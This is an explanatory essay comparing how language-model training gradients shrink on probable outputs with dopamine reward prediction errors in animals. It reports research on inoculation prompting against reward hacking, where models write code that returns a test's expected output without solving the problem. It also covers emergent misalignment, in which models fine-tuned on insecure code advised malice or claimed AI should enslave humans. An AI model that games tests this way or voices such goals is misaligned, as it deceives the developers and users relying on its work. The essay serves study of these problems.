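# Likelihood surprise in language models and reward prediction error in brains

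## How two kinds of surprise came to be compared

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on examples, and an example generally changes the model less if the model already gave it a high probability. Animals also learn less from what they expect. Many of the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation, respond strongly to an unexpected reward and weakly to one that the animal has learned to predict. The two effects are easy to compare because both are called surprise and both are related to how much a learner changes. The first is a version of the second only if the improbability of an output and the unexpectedness of a reward are the same thing, or at least rise and fall together.

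An experiment on cheating in computer code shows why the comparison is attractive. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on basic programming problems. Each problem came with one test, consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should return for it. The researchers prepared training answers that cheated by returning the test's output without computing it, so they passed the test but failed on most other inputs. One copy's prompts simply asked it to solve the problem. The other copy trained on the same problems and answers, but its prompts also told it to write code that works only on the given test. The researchers then gave both copies new problems without that instruction and ran the resulting programs on further tests that the prompts did not show. The copy that had been told to cheat during training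 cheated less and solved more of the problems correctly.

This looks backwards, because every answer in both training sets was a cheat, yet the copy that had explicit encouragement picked up less of the habit.

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. The added instruction is an inoculation prompt. Developers use it to ask for an unwanted behavior during training, then remove it afterward so that the behavior spreads less. A second team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), had the same idea at the same time and supplied the name. Their paper, which shares its main title with the first, is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training data "less surprising" to the model, and that this reduces the pressure on the model "to globally update".

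### What training changes in a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text that the model starts from, called the prompt, usually contains a user's request, often after a system prompt with general instructions.

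Every token probability depends on the prompt. If the prompt only asks for a function that adds up a list, a program that always returns 12 is unlikely. If the prompt also says that only one test matters and that the expected answer is 12, the same program becomes much more likely, at least in a model that follows instructions well.

The standard measure of how surprising a token is to a language model is surprisal, a logarithmic quantity that is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), which compares language models with brain scans, describes the usual link to training. The model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the surprisal of the token that actually came next. Likelihood surprise is a broader term for any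 measure of how improbable an output is under the model. None of these measures depends on whether the output is any good, so a cheating program and a correct one can have the same surprisal.

The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. All else equal, a larger gradient produces a larger change to the model.

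Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialized dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, developers provide prompts with fixed example responses, and training raises the probability of those responses without anyone scoring them. In the experiment on cheating code, the cheats became more probable only because they were in the dataset.

### The explanation from surprise

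Fine-tuning data often show a behavior that the model does not yet have, and training closes the gap. The parameters may change so that the model behaves differently everywhere, or only after prompts like those in the training data. Tan and colleagues take the broad change to be the default. An inoculation prompt makes the behavior more probable before training begins, so training has less of a gap to close and there is less pressure toward a broad change. When the prompt is removed, the model behaves more as it did before fine-tuning.

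In a short account of their own work, Wichers and colleagues give nearly the same reason. A model that already cheats when told to does not need to learn cheating from the data, so training puts less pressure on it to internalize the behavior. They also report that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to protect better against it afterward. The model in the opening case is an exception, because the prompts protected it even though they had not led it to cheat beforehand. The researchers attribute this to its poor grasp of instructions. The explanation could still hold, but only with the extra assumption that the prompts made cheating answers somewhat more probable, though not enough for them to appear in samples.

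Tan and colleagues present their account as a suggestion and say a fuller one is still to come. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues later gave it some support in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026). They found that inoculation prompts lower the loss on data showing the unwanted trait, though they do not claim a complete explanation. Inoculation does not erase the behavior. Later prompts can bring it back, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines why some do so more strongly than others.

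The word "globally" matters in the explanation because narrow training can have surprisingly wide effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, even on questions unrelated to programming. The researchers call this broad misbehavior after narrow training emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that both the prompts and the content of the misbehavior lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and that the misbehavior reflect a real change in behavior. Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that it depends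 heavily on superficial features of the training data.

One control experiment by Betley and colleagues closely resembles inoculation. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for example for teaching purposes, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. Tan and colleagues class such a request as a kind of inoculation, which fits their view that the code had become less surprising. Betley and colleagues instead propose that the result depends on the intent the training examples seem to show, since supplying a security hole on request does not suggest malice the way slipping one into a stranger's program does. The two readings are compatible, but the first concerns how probable the behavior was and the second concerns what kind of assistant would produce it, and neither involves a reward.

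### From a small gradient to a small reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training a language model, uses reward. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models as follows. The model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The value of a state is the reward expected from there onward if the policy stays the same.

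The reward is a number, and people decide how to award it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for instance, samples many answers to a physics problem and gives more weight to those that reach the correct result. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model produces the answers, and training weights them by their reward. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses that exist before training starts, without scoring them.

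A reward prediction error is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. It is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they turn out as expected. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* recounts how work on temporal-difference learning, a computer science method that updates predictions of reward step by step, showed that the responses of some dopamine cells closely parallel reward prediction errors. The parallel concerns brief rises and falls in dopamine. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes these from the slowly varying background level, whose role is even more controversial.

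An inoculation prompt makes the behavior less surprising, so the gradient shrinks. The gradient is what changes the model, much as dopamine is thought to drive learning in the brain. The dopamine response also shrinks when an event is expected. On this line of thought, the small gradient is a small reward prediction error.

Tan and colleagues do not take this step, though a reader might, given their explanation and its use of the word "surprising". *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) perhaps comes closest in the technical literature. It describes inoculation as "explaining away" the unwanted behavior and calls what remains for training to teach a "residual reward". But this reward is implicit, defined by comparing how probable a response is under the flawed supervision with how probable it already was under the original model. That quantity can be mathematically useful and still may have little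 to do with the juice a monkey receives as a reward.

One reason to doubt the comparison is that likelihood surprise concerns what the model does, while a reward prediction error concerns the reward the learner gets for it. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket every Friday will almost certainly buy one this Friday, but if it wins, the reward prediction error will be very large because the prize far exceeds what the buyer had reason to expect. Both teams also used only supervised fine-tuning in their inoculation experiments. Since that training involved no reward, it is not obvious what a reward prediction error would refer to.

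Still, likelihood surprise and reward prediction error might coincide under particular conditions, or one might track the other closely enough for practical purposes. If this comparison failed, that would not refute other comparisons between language models and brains. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes units inside a language model that it calls "dopamine neurons" because their activity tracks errors in expected success. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likens predicting tokens to the brain's prediction of its next sensory input, a comparison that does not depend on dopamine.

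### What depends on the answer

The comparison matters in practice because an inoculation prompt in effect gives a model permission to do something its developers would otherwise not want. If the smaller gradient really is a smaller reward prediction error, we could also learn something about people from experiments on prompted models. A trainee who takes a shortcut at a supervisor's request should form less of a habit than one who takes it unasked, because permission made the act expected and so shrank the dopamine response to the reward. The same prediction would apply to brain-like AI, meaning future systems that learn roughly as brains do. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behavior of brains and of such systems. If so, the effect of permission on reward prediction errors would matter a great deal for how these systems turn out.

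If the two quantities differ, the prediction loses this support. Permission can make the trainee more likely to take the shortcut without changing its payoff or the trainee's estimate of that payoff. The time saved would then be as pleasant a surprise as before, and the habit could form as strongly as it would without permission. Permission might still weaken the habit in another way, such as by changing what the trainee infers about their own character from the act, which would be closer to the explanation that Betley and colleagues favor. But the size of a language model's gradient is not evidence that people interpret their actions this way.

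## Why likely outputs produce small gradients

To predict the next token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

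The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an example in which the categories cat, chicken and dog have logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Suppose these three words are a model's entire vocabulary and the text so far is "The farmer fed the". Raising e to each logit gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1. Dividing each by that total gives "cat" a probability of 0.21, "chicken" 0.69 and "dog" 0.10.

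If the training text continues with "chicken", training should raise the log-probability of that word. Write z(y) for the logit of a token y, π(y) for its probability, and exp(x) for e to the power x. The logarithm of the softmax formula is then

log π(y) = z(y) − log [ sum of exp(z(k)) over all tokens k ]

The gradient with respect to the logits lists how fast this log-probability changes as each logit increases. The first term, z(y), changes at a rate of 1 with y's own logit and 0 with every other logit. The second term changes with the logit of token j at a rate of exp(z(j)) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, which is π(j) by the definition of softmax. Subtracting gives 1 − π(y) for the token in the training text and −π(j) for every other token j. In vector form, the gradient is the one-hot vector for y (1 in y's place and 0 elsewhere) minus the vector of probabilities.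 The loss is minus the log-probability, so its gradient has the same size and the opposite sign.

For "chicken" the gradient is (0, 1, 0) − (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) = (−0.21, 0.31, −0.10). If the text had continued with "dog", it would have been (−0.21, −0.69, 0.90). The usual measure of a gradient's size is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length is 0.39 for "chicken" and 1.15 for "dog". Adding each gradient to the original logits would raise the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.78, but that of "dog" from 0.10 to 0.33. Real training changes the parameters instead of the logits, and in much smaller steps, but the likely word still has less probability left to gain.

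### Surprisal and gradient size

Surprisal and 1 − π both fall as a token becomes more likely. They are nearly equal for likely tokens but differ greatly for unlikely ones, as these values show (a nat is the unit of surprisal when using the natural logarithm).

| Token probability π | Surprisal in nats | 1 − π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
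| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

Between the last two rows, surprisal doubles while 1 − π increases by about one percent. Surprisal has no upper limit, because a probability can always be smaller, but 1 − π cannot exceed 1. A very unlikely token contributes almost nothing to the softmax total, so a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by nearly the same amount, and never by more.

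An inoculation prompt that made a cheating token a hundred times more likely, by raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, would halve the loss on that token but barely change its logit gradient. So the fall in loss that Grant and colleagues measured does not by itself show how much the gradient shrank.

### From the logits to the parameters

A model computes its logits at the end of a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own parameters to transform a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. To find the gradient for earlier layers, a computer works backward from the logits, multiplying the gradient at each layer by how strongly that layer's output depends on its input.

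The calculation is exact at the output layer. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for that layer's parameters as the logit gradient multiplied by the activations entering the layer, apart from a weight. The size of the parameter gradient is therefore proportional to the length of the logit gradient, so halving that length halves the parameter gradient if the activations stay the same.

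For deeper layers, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved a pair of bounds. The gradient that a single token produces at the activations of any layer satisfies

A × |w| × (1 − π) ≤ size of gradient ≤ B × |w| × (1 − π)

Here w is the weight training gives the token. It is roughly the advantage in the reinforcement learning they studied, and 1 in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A and B are constants that do not depend on the token's probability.

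The proof starts with the gradient at the logits. If w is 1, this gradient is shortest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens and longest, at √2 × (1 − π), when one other token has all of it. In the farmer example, the gradient for "dog" has length 1.15, within the possible range of 1.10 to 1.27. Each layer can then stretch or shrink the gradient during backpropagation. Yang and colleagues assume that each layer's factor stays between two positive constants, and A and B contain the products of those constants.

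They consider the assumption mild, but multiplying the factors across many layers can leave the bounds far apart. With 28 layers and a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 at each, the product can range from about 0.05 to 14. The proof therefore does not rule out a token with probability 0.99 producing a larger gradient than one with probability 0.5. The lower bound also has a problem at the output layer, because that layer turns a few thousand activations into logits for a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens, so some patterns in the logit gradient must cancel completely during backpropagation. The upper bound does not have this problem, and it matters more here because it forces the gradient toward zero as the token's probability approaches 1.

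In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that in supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient with respect to the parameters is at least a constant times 1 − π. They assume that small parameter changes can move the logits in any direction. The exact formula from Deng and colleagues shows that this holds for a single token whenever training can freely adjust the output layer.

Measurements suggest that gradients in actual models follow token probability more regularly than the proofs require. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with about seven billion parameters, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They sorted the tokens of its answers into four groups by probability, the lowest below 0.25 and the highest above 0.75, and averaged the results over ten random batches. The size of the gradient over all the model's parameters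 was roughly proportional to 1 − π. *ConfPO* (2025) found a similar pattern in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Tokens with below-average probability had larger gradients throughout training.

### Uncertainty before the token appears

Surprisal and 1 − π both depend on which token comes next. Entropy can be computed before that token is known, because it is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. It is low when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over several.

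Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) proved in *GMTS* that as the next token's probability π approaches 1, the logarithm of the logit gradient's size divided by the logarithm of the entropy also approaches 1. The gradient and the entropy therefore shrink together, though not quite in proportion. If 1 − π falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and a single other token has the remaining probability, the gradient becomes ten times smaller and the entropy about seven times smaller. Within individual answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the relation between the tokens' entropy and their log-probability gradients was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The relation did not hold between answers once the gradients included the weights from reinforcement learning, because tokens with equal entropy then had different gradients if their answers had earned different rewards.

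The result applies to tokens that had most of the probability, as most tokens a model generates do. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that high-entropy tokens also dominate the gradient in supervised fine-tuning, and compares them with confident positions where the training token was nearly certain. But fixed training text can also contain a token to which a confident model gave low probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the text contains another to which it gave 0.001, entropy is very low but the logit gradient is close to its maximum length. Likelihood surprise is therefore a better guide to gradient size than entropy when the responses come from a dataset.

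### How a few tokens can dominate a response

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The log-probability of the response and the gradient of that log-probability are therefore both sums over tokens. If a response has 95 tokens with probability 0.99 and five with probability 0.1, the values of 1 − π add up to 0.95 for the likely tokens and 4.5 for the unlikely ones. The five unlikely tokens account for 83 percent of the total.

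That calculation adds only the sizes of the gradients, but training adds them as vectors, which can reinforce or cancel one another. If all 100 gradients were at right angles, the five unlikely tokens would dominate even more. If the likely tokens' gradients all pointed the same way while the unlikely tokens' gradients opposed one another, the likely tokens could matter much more than their share suggests.

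Fine-tuning data are often lopsided in this way. *SoFT* (2026) reports that in one collection of computer terminal sessions, 87 percent of tokens already had a probability above 0.9 before fine-tuning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that about 55 percent of the tokens in long reasoning examples had a loss below 0.1 (a probability above roughly 0.9) before training. After training, the share was about 75 percent for one set of examples. Deng and colleagues saw the same concentration late in reinforcement learning, when an update changed the probability of more than 99 percent of tokens by less than 0.06.

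*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that common phrases use up the training effort because they are so much more frequent than important tokens. This is possible in principle, since about 90 tokens with probability 0.99 match one with probability 0.1 if their gradients all point the same way, and common phrases may outnumber important tokens by more than that. The effect seems most plausible early in training, before the common phrases have become likely. But the paper compares the average gradient of an easy token with that of a hard one, and in that form its claim conflicts with the measurements above if "easy" means likely.

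The difference between the probability of a token and that of a whole response is also relevant to the small coding model that inoculation prompts protected even though the prompts had not made it cheat. A cheating response can be too rare to show up in a modest number of samples even when its individual tokens are fairly likely. For example, a response of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, appears about once in a thousand attempts. If a prompt had raised the probability of each token from 0.1 to 0.5, 1 − π would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 for each token, with hardly any visible cheating.

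### Direction

A gradient also has a direction, which specifies which parameters it would raise or lower and in what proportions. This determines what else changes when a model learns a particular token.

Suppose training takes a small step to make one output more likely. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses a standard approximation for the effect on a second output, in which its log-probability changes by the inner product of its gradient and the step. For plain gradient training, this equals the step size times the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A smaller training gradient can therefore have a larger side effect. For example, one of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.4 changes the second output's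 log-probability twice as much as one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their decomposition of this effect. One factor is the error at the logits, which is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector. Another is the kernel, which measures how far a change made for one prompt carries over to a different prompt. An inoculation prompt changes the training text, so it could change the kernel as well as the error. If the behavior then spreads less to ordinary prompts, a smaller error or a weaker connection between the prompts could explain it.

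Yang and colleagues found that these side effects can be strong. When they updated their puzzle-solving model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they trained on those likely tokens alone. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens that training was supposed to reinforce became more likely, because their own gradients were too small to outweigh the effects of the others. Even so, leaving the likely tokens out of training clearly hurt the model's performance.

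Grant and colleagues changed the direction of the gradient during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on malicious answers for one pass through the data, and another model then rated its responses for evil from 0 to 100. Ordinary training produced a score of 90.0. The researchers had already found a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes evil responses from harmless ones. When they forced the part of the gradient along that direction to point away from evil, the score was 0.5. Doing the same along a random direction gave 91.5. Deleting the part along the original direction gave 89.6, so the rest of the gradient was enough to teach the trait. Forcing the gradient toward evil could make a model evil even when the training data was harmless, although this kind of forcing also made responses much less coherent.

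### The absence of reward

In supervised fine-tuning, the logit gradient depends only on the model's logits and the next token in the training text. It does not depend on a score for the answer or an estimate of future reward. In the bounds from Yang and colleagues, reward can enter only through the weight w, which is 1 in supervised fine-tuning regardless of the answer's quality.

The size of a gradient is also a poor guide to whether a token is worth learning. Liu and colleagues asked a language model to separate the tokens that carry an answer's reasoning from interchangeable phrasing, and found that most of the unlikely tokens were interchangeable phrasing. Training one model only on tokens above a probability threshold gave an average accuracy of 52.3 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 41.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. In preference training, however, *ConfPO* got better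 results from the unlikely tokens alone than from all tokens.

The logit gradient is still a kind of prediction error, which may be part of why the comparison with dopamine comes easily. Dive into Deep Learning describes the gradient of the loss as prediction minus observation, the same form it takes when a model predicts a number under squared loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the prediction is a set of token probabilities and the observation is the token in the dataset.

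## Reward prediction error and the evidence from dopamine

The prediction in a reward prediction error is an amount of reward. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this kind of error into an equation in 1972, partly to explain why animals sometimes learn almost nothing about a cue that reward reliably follows.

Leon Kamin first demonstrated an effect called blocking in rats in the late 1960s. Suppose a rat has learned that food always follows a light. An experimenter then plays a sound whenever the light comes on, and food still follows. The sound now predicts food as reliably as the light. Yet when the rat later hears the sound alone, it hardly reacts, whereas a rat with no earlier training on the light would have learned about the sound from the same trials. A cue and a reward occurring close together is therefore not enough for learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in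 *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit blocking with firmly establishing the idea that learning depends on violated predictions.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is

change in a cue's prediction = learning rate × (reward − total prediction)

The total prediction is the sum of the predictions from every cue present, and the difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of one food pellet, the prediction from a light rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first trial, then to 0.75 and 0.875 on the next two. If the sound is then presented with the light, the error is only 0.125. Each cue gains half of that, the total reaches 1, and learning stops with the sound's prediction at 0.0625. If both cues had started from 0, the sound's prediction would have reached 0.5, eight times as much.

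The rule also implies that a bigger reward should undo blocking. If the light already predicts one pellet and the experimenter gives two when the sound is added, the error is 1 and the sound gains 0.5. Experiments have confirmed that changing the amount restores learning. Changing the reward's sensory properties can also restore it, which an error about amount alone does not explain.

### Errors from moment to moment

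Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single event, so it has nothing to say about when the reward comes or what happens when one cue precedes another. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to successive moments, and the result was temporal-difference learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, applied it to dopamine. They define the value V(t) at time t as the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the trial, with later rewards counting for less:

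V(t) = expected value of [ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. Everything after the first term equals γ times the value at the next moment. If the values are right, then, V(t) equals the expected value of r(t) + γV(t+1). The temporal-difference error measures how far a single step departs from this:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

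After each step, the learner adds the learning rate times δ to V(now). It can therefore correct its estimates during the trial, without remembering the whole trial and waiting for the outcome.

Suppose a light comes on, there is a pause, and a monkey then gets one drop of juice. The monkey learns one value for the light and one for the pause, both starting at 0. The value before the light stays at 0 because the monkey cannot tell when the next light will come. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1.

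On the first trial, the only error is at the juice, where δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, going from the light to the pause gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the value of the light rises to 0.25. The juice then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating these updates produces the following errors.

| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
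|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, where it remains because the light is still unexpected and predicts juice. In every rewarded trial the three errors add up to one drop, the difference between what the monkey gets and what it expected before the light. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With γ at 0.9, the error at the light would settle at 0.81 instead of 1, since the juice is two steps away.

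### An amount of reward

Every term in δ is an amount of reward, so the formula does not include the probability of the monkey's action. That probability is easy to confuse with the prediction error because the two often change together. As a monkey learns the task, it becomes more likely to reach for the lever that delivers the juice and comes to expect the juice. Late in training, a probable reach is therefore followed by a small error. But an unusually large reward after the same reach would still produce a large error, as with the weekly lottery ticket.

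Action probabilities can still affect the error indirectly, because a value is an average over what the animal might do next. Suppose a rat at a junction in a maze turns left nine times out of ten. If there is one pellet on the left and nothing on the right, the junction is worth 0.9 pellets, and that value would change if the rat turned left more or less often. If there is one pellet on each side, the junction is worth one pellet however often the rat turns left, and a rare turn to the right produces no error.

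Dopamine neurons also seem to respond to the amount of reward. Schultz reports in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) that their response to a reward varies with the difference between its value and the value the animal expected. Their firing rate can rise further above its usual level than it can fall below it, because it cannot drop below zero.

### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz and colleagues compared the theory with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons now fired a burst just after the light and no longer responded to the juice.

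When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing else marked the moment, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. The three findings match the first row and the last two rows of the table.

Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. A piece of apple and a drop of juice produced similar bursts, while a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth produced none. The neurons also responded briefly to some new stimuli unrelated to reward.

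The timing data fit the simplest temporal-difference model less well. When juice that a monkey fully expected came half a second early or late, dopamine neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Their firing rate dropped at the usual time only if the juice was late. In the simplest model, the rate should also drop after early juice, because the model still predicts juice at the usual time. The model can avoid this if early juice cancels the remaining prediction, but that requires an assumption about how the monkey represents its situation. Much of the later dispute over dopamine is about assumptions of this kind.

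Recordings cannot show that the bursts cause learning. In a blocking experiment, the animal learns little about the added cue, and neurons thought to release dopamine respond little or not at all to the reward. This suggests that the animal may learn little because the burst is missing, but researchers had to restore the burst to test that.

### Putting back the missing burst

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They could make dopamine neurons fire in a rat's ventral tegmental area, a small region in the midbrain, by shining a laser through an implanted fiber.

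The rats first learned over about two weeks that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound was playing. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats could still get sugar water. A day later, the researchers presented the light without the sound or any sugar water and measured how long the rats spent in the port. A preliminary experiment without lasers had confirmed that this procedure produces blocking.

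In the main experiment, one group of rats received a second of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar water during the four days of combined cues. One control group received the same pulses between trials. Another received them with the sugar water but lacked the gene that made the neurons sensitive to the laser. When the flashing light was first presented alone, the first group spent more time in the port than either control group. The difference faded quickly, and over all three presentations it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

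Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had made the sugar water more desirable, which would have produced an ordinary prediction error. They paired stimulation with one of two flavors of sugar water that rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavor.

The researchers also used the laser to counter negative errors. Rats that had learned to expect sugar water after a sound instead received plain water or nothing. Those stimulated at the time of the expected reward kept going to the port more than controls did. Among rats that received nothing, this difference persisted the next day without the laser. Stimulation did not fully preserve the earlier behavior, perhaps because it did not completely cancel the natural drop in firing.

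These results show that an artificial burst of dopamine can make rats learn where they otherwise would not, but it is less certain what they learn. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. The rats learned to associate the cues with what came next, but the cues did not gain value. In the temporal-difference model, a positive error should have added value to the preceding cue.

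Another experiment favors the temporal-difference account, in which the burst at the cue is an error caused by the cue's unexpected arrival rather than the prediction itself, V. If the burst were the prediction, suppressing it should prevent blocking, because the reward would be surprising again. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) suppressed dopamine activity at the start of a cue that already signaled reward. Blocking still occurred, but rats failed to learn about another cue that came before this one, as expected if the burst is the error that drives learning about the earlier cue.

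### Learning backward from the reward

An animal could instead learn about cues by searching its memory, when a reward arrives, for what came before. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, built a model on this principle called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). It measures how much more often a cue precedes reward than chance would explain, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the result into a forecast. For instance, if there are 10 rewards and 20 cues in an hour, and a cue preceded 8 of the rewards, then reward follows the cue about 40 percent of the time. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

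In simulations, the model also reproduced many of the classic findings, including blocking and the responses to different amounts and probabilities of reward, so those findings cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests to distinguish them, and measured dopamine release in mice in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction error is strongest. The results of all eleven tests favored their model.

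In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, the response should have been greatest for the first drops and then shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to discover that they liked the sugar water.

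Several other tests used a sound followed by sugar water. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between them from 3 to 9 seconds, discounting should have reduced the dopamine response to the sound. If γ were 0.9 per second, the sound's value would fall from 73 percent of the reward to 39 percent. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. When the researchers stopped giving the reward, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound still produced a dopamine response long afterward.

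The researchers also looked for the intermediate stage in the table, where the error occurs during the pause as it moves from the juice back to the light. They saw the response to the cue grow without any such movement, although Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift the same year. In another test, the mice received two cues in sequence and then a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the reward. This should have prevented the mice from learning about the first cue, but all of them learned.

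Jeong and colleagues concede that some version of temporal-difference learning might still fit their data, because theorists can choose what counts as a separate situation with its own value. They consider this freedom a weakness because it makes the theory hard to refute. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a reply in The Transmitter by a researcher who works on temporal-difference accounts, starts from the same freedom. It objects that the tests considered only simple versions of a broad class of models, and that modified versions can explain some of the results. A fair test would target something that all versions share.

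The author's group had run an experiment of that kind in 2020. Without a reward, the temporal-difference error depends only on the change in value from one moment to the next. The researchers therefore had mice travel toward a reward in virtual reality and suddenly moved them nearer to it or farther away. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back. Jeong and colleagues claim that their model reproduces these results, but the reply's author ran their code and disagrees. The author also points out that ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a reward fails to come if that reward was 90 percent likely than if it was 10 percent likely.

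More recent experiments have not settled the matter. Qian and colleagues gave animals rewards beyond those that followed a cue. These extra rewards weakened the response to the cue more when no other cue preceded them, which the researchers took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) offers a backward-looking explanation, in which animals treat different cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If some cue precedes every reward, the general link between cues and reward survives, and this preserves the link between the original cue and the reward.

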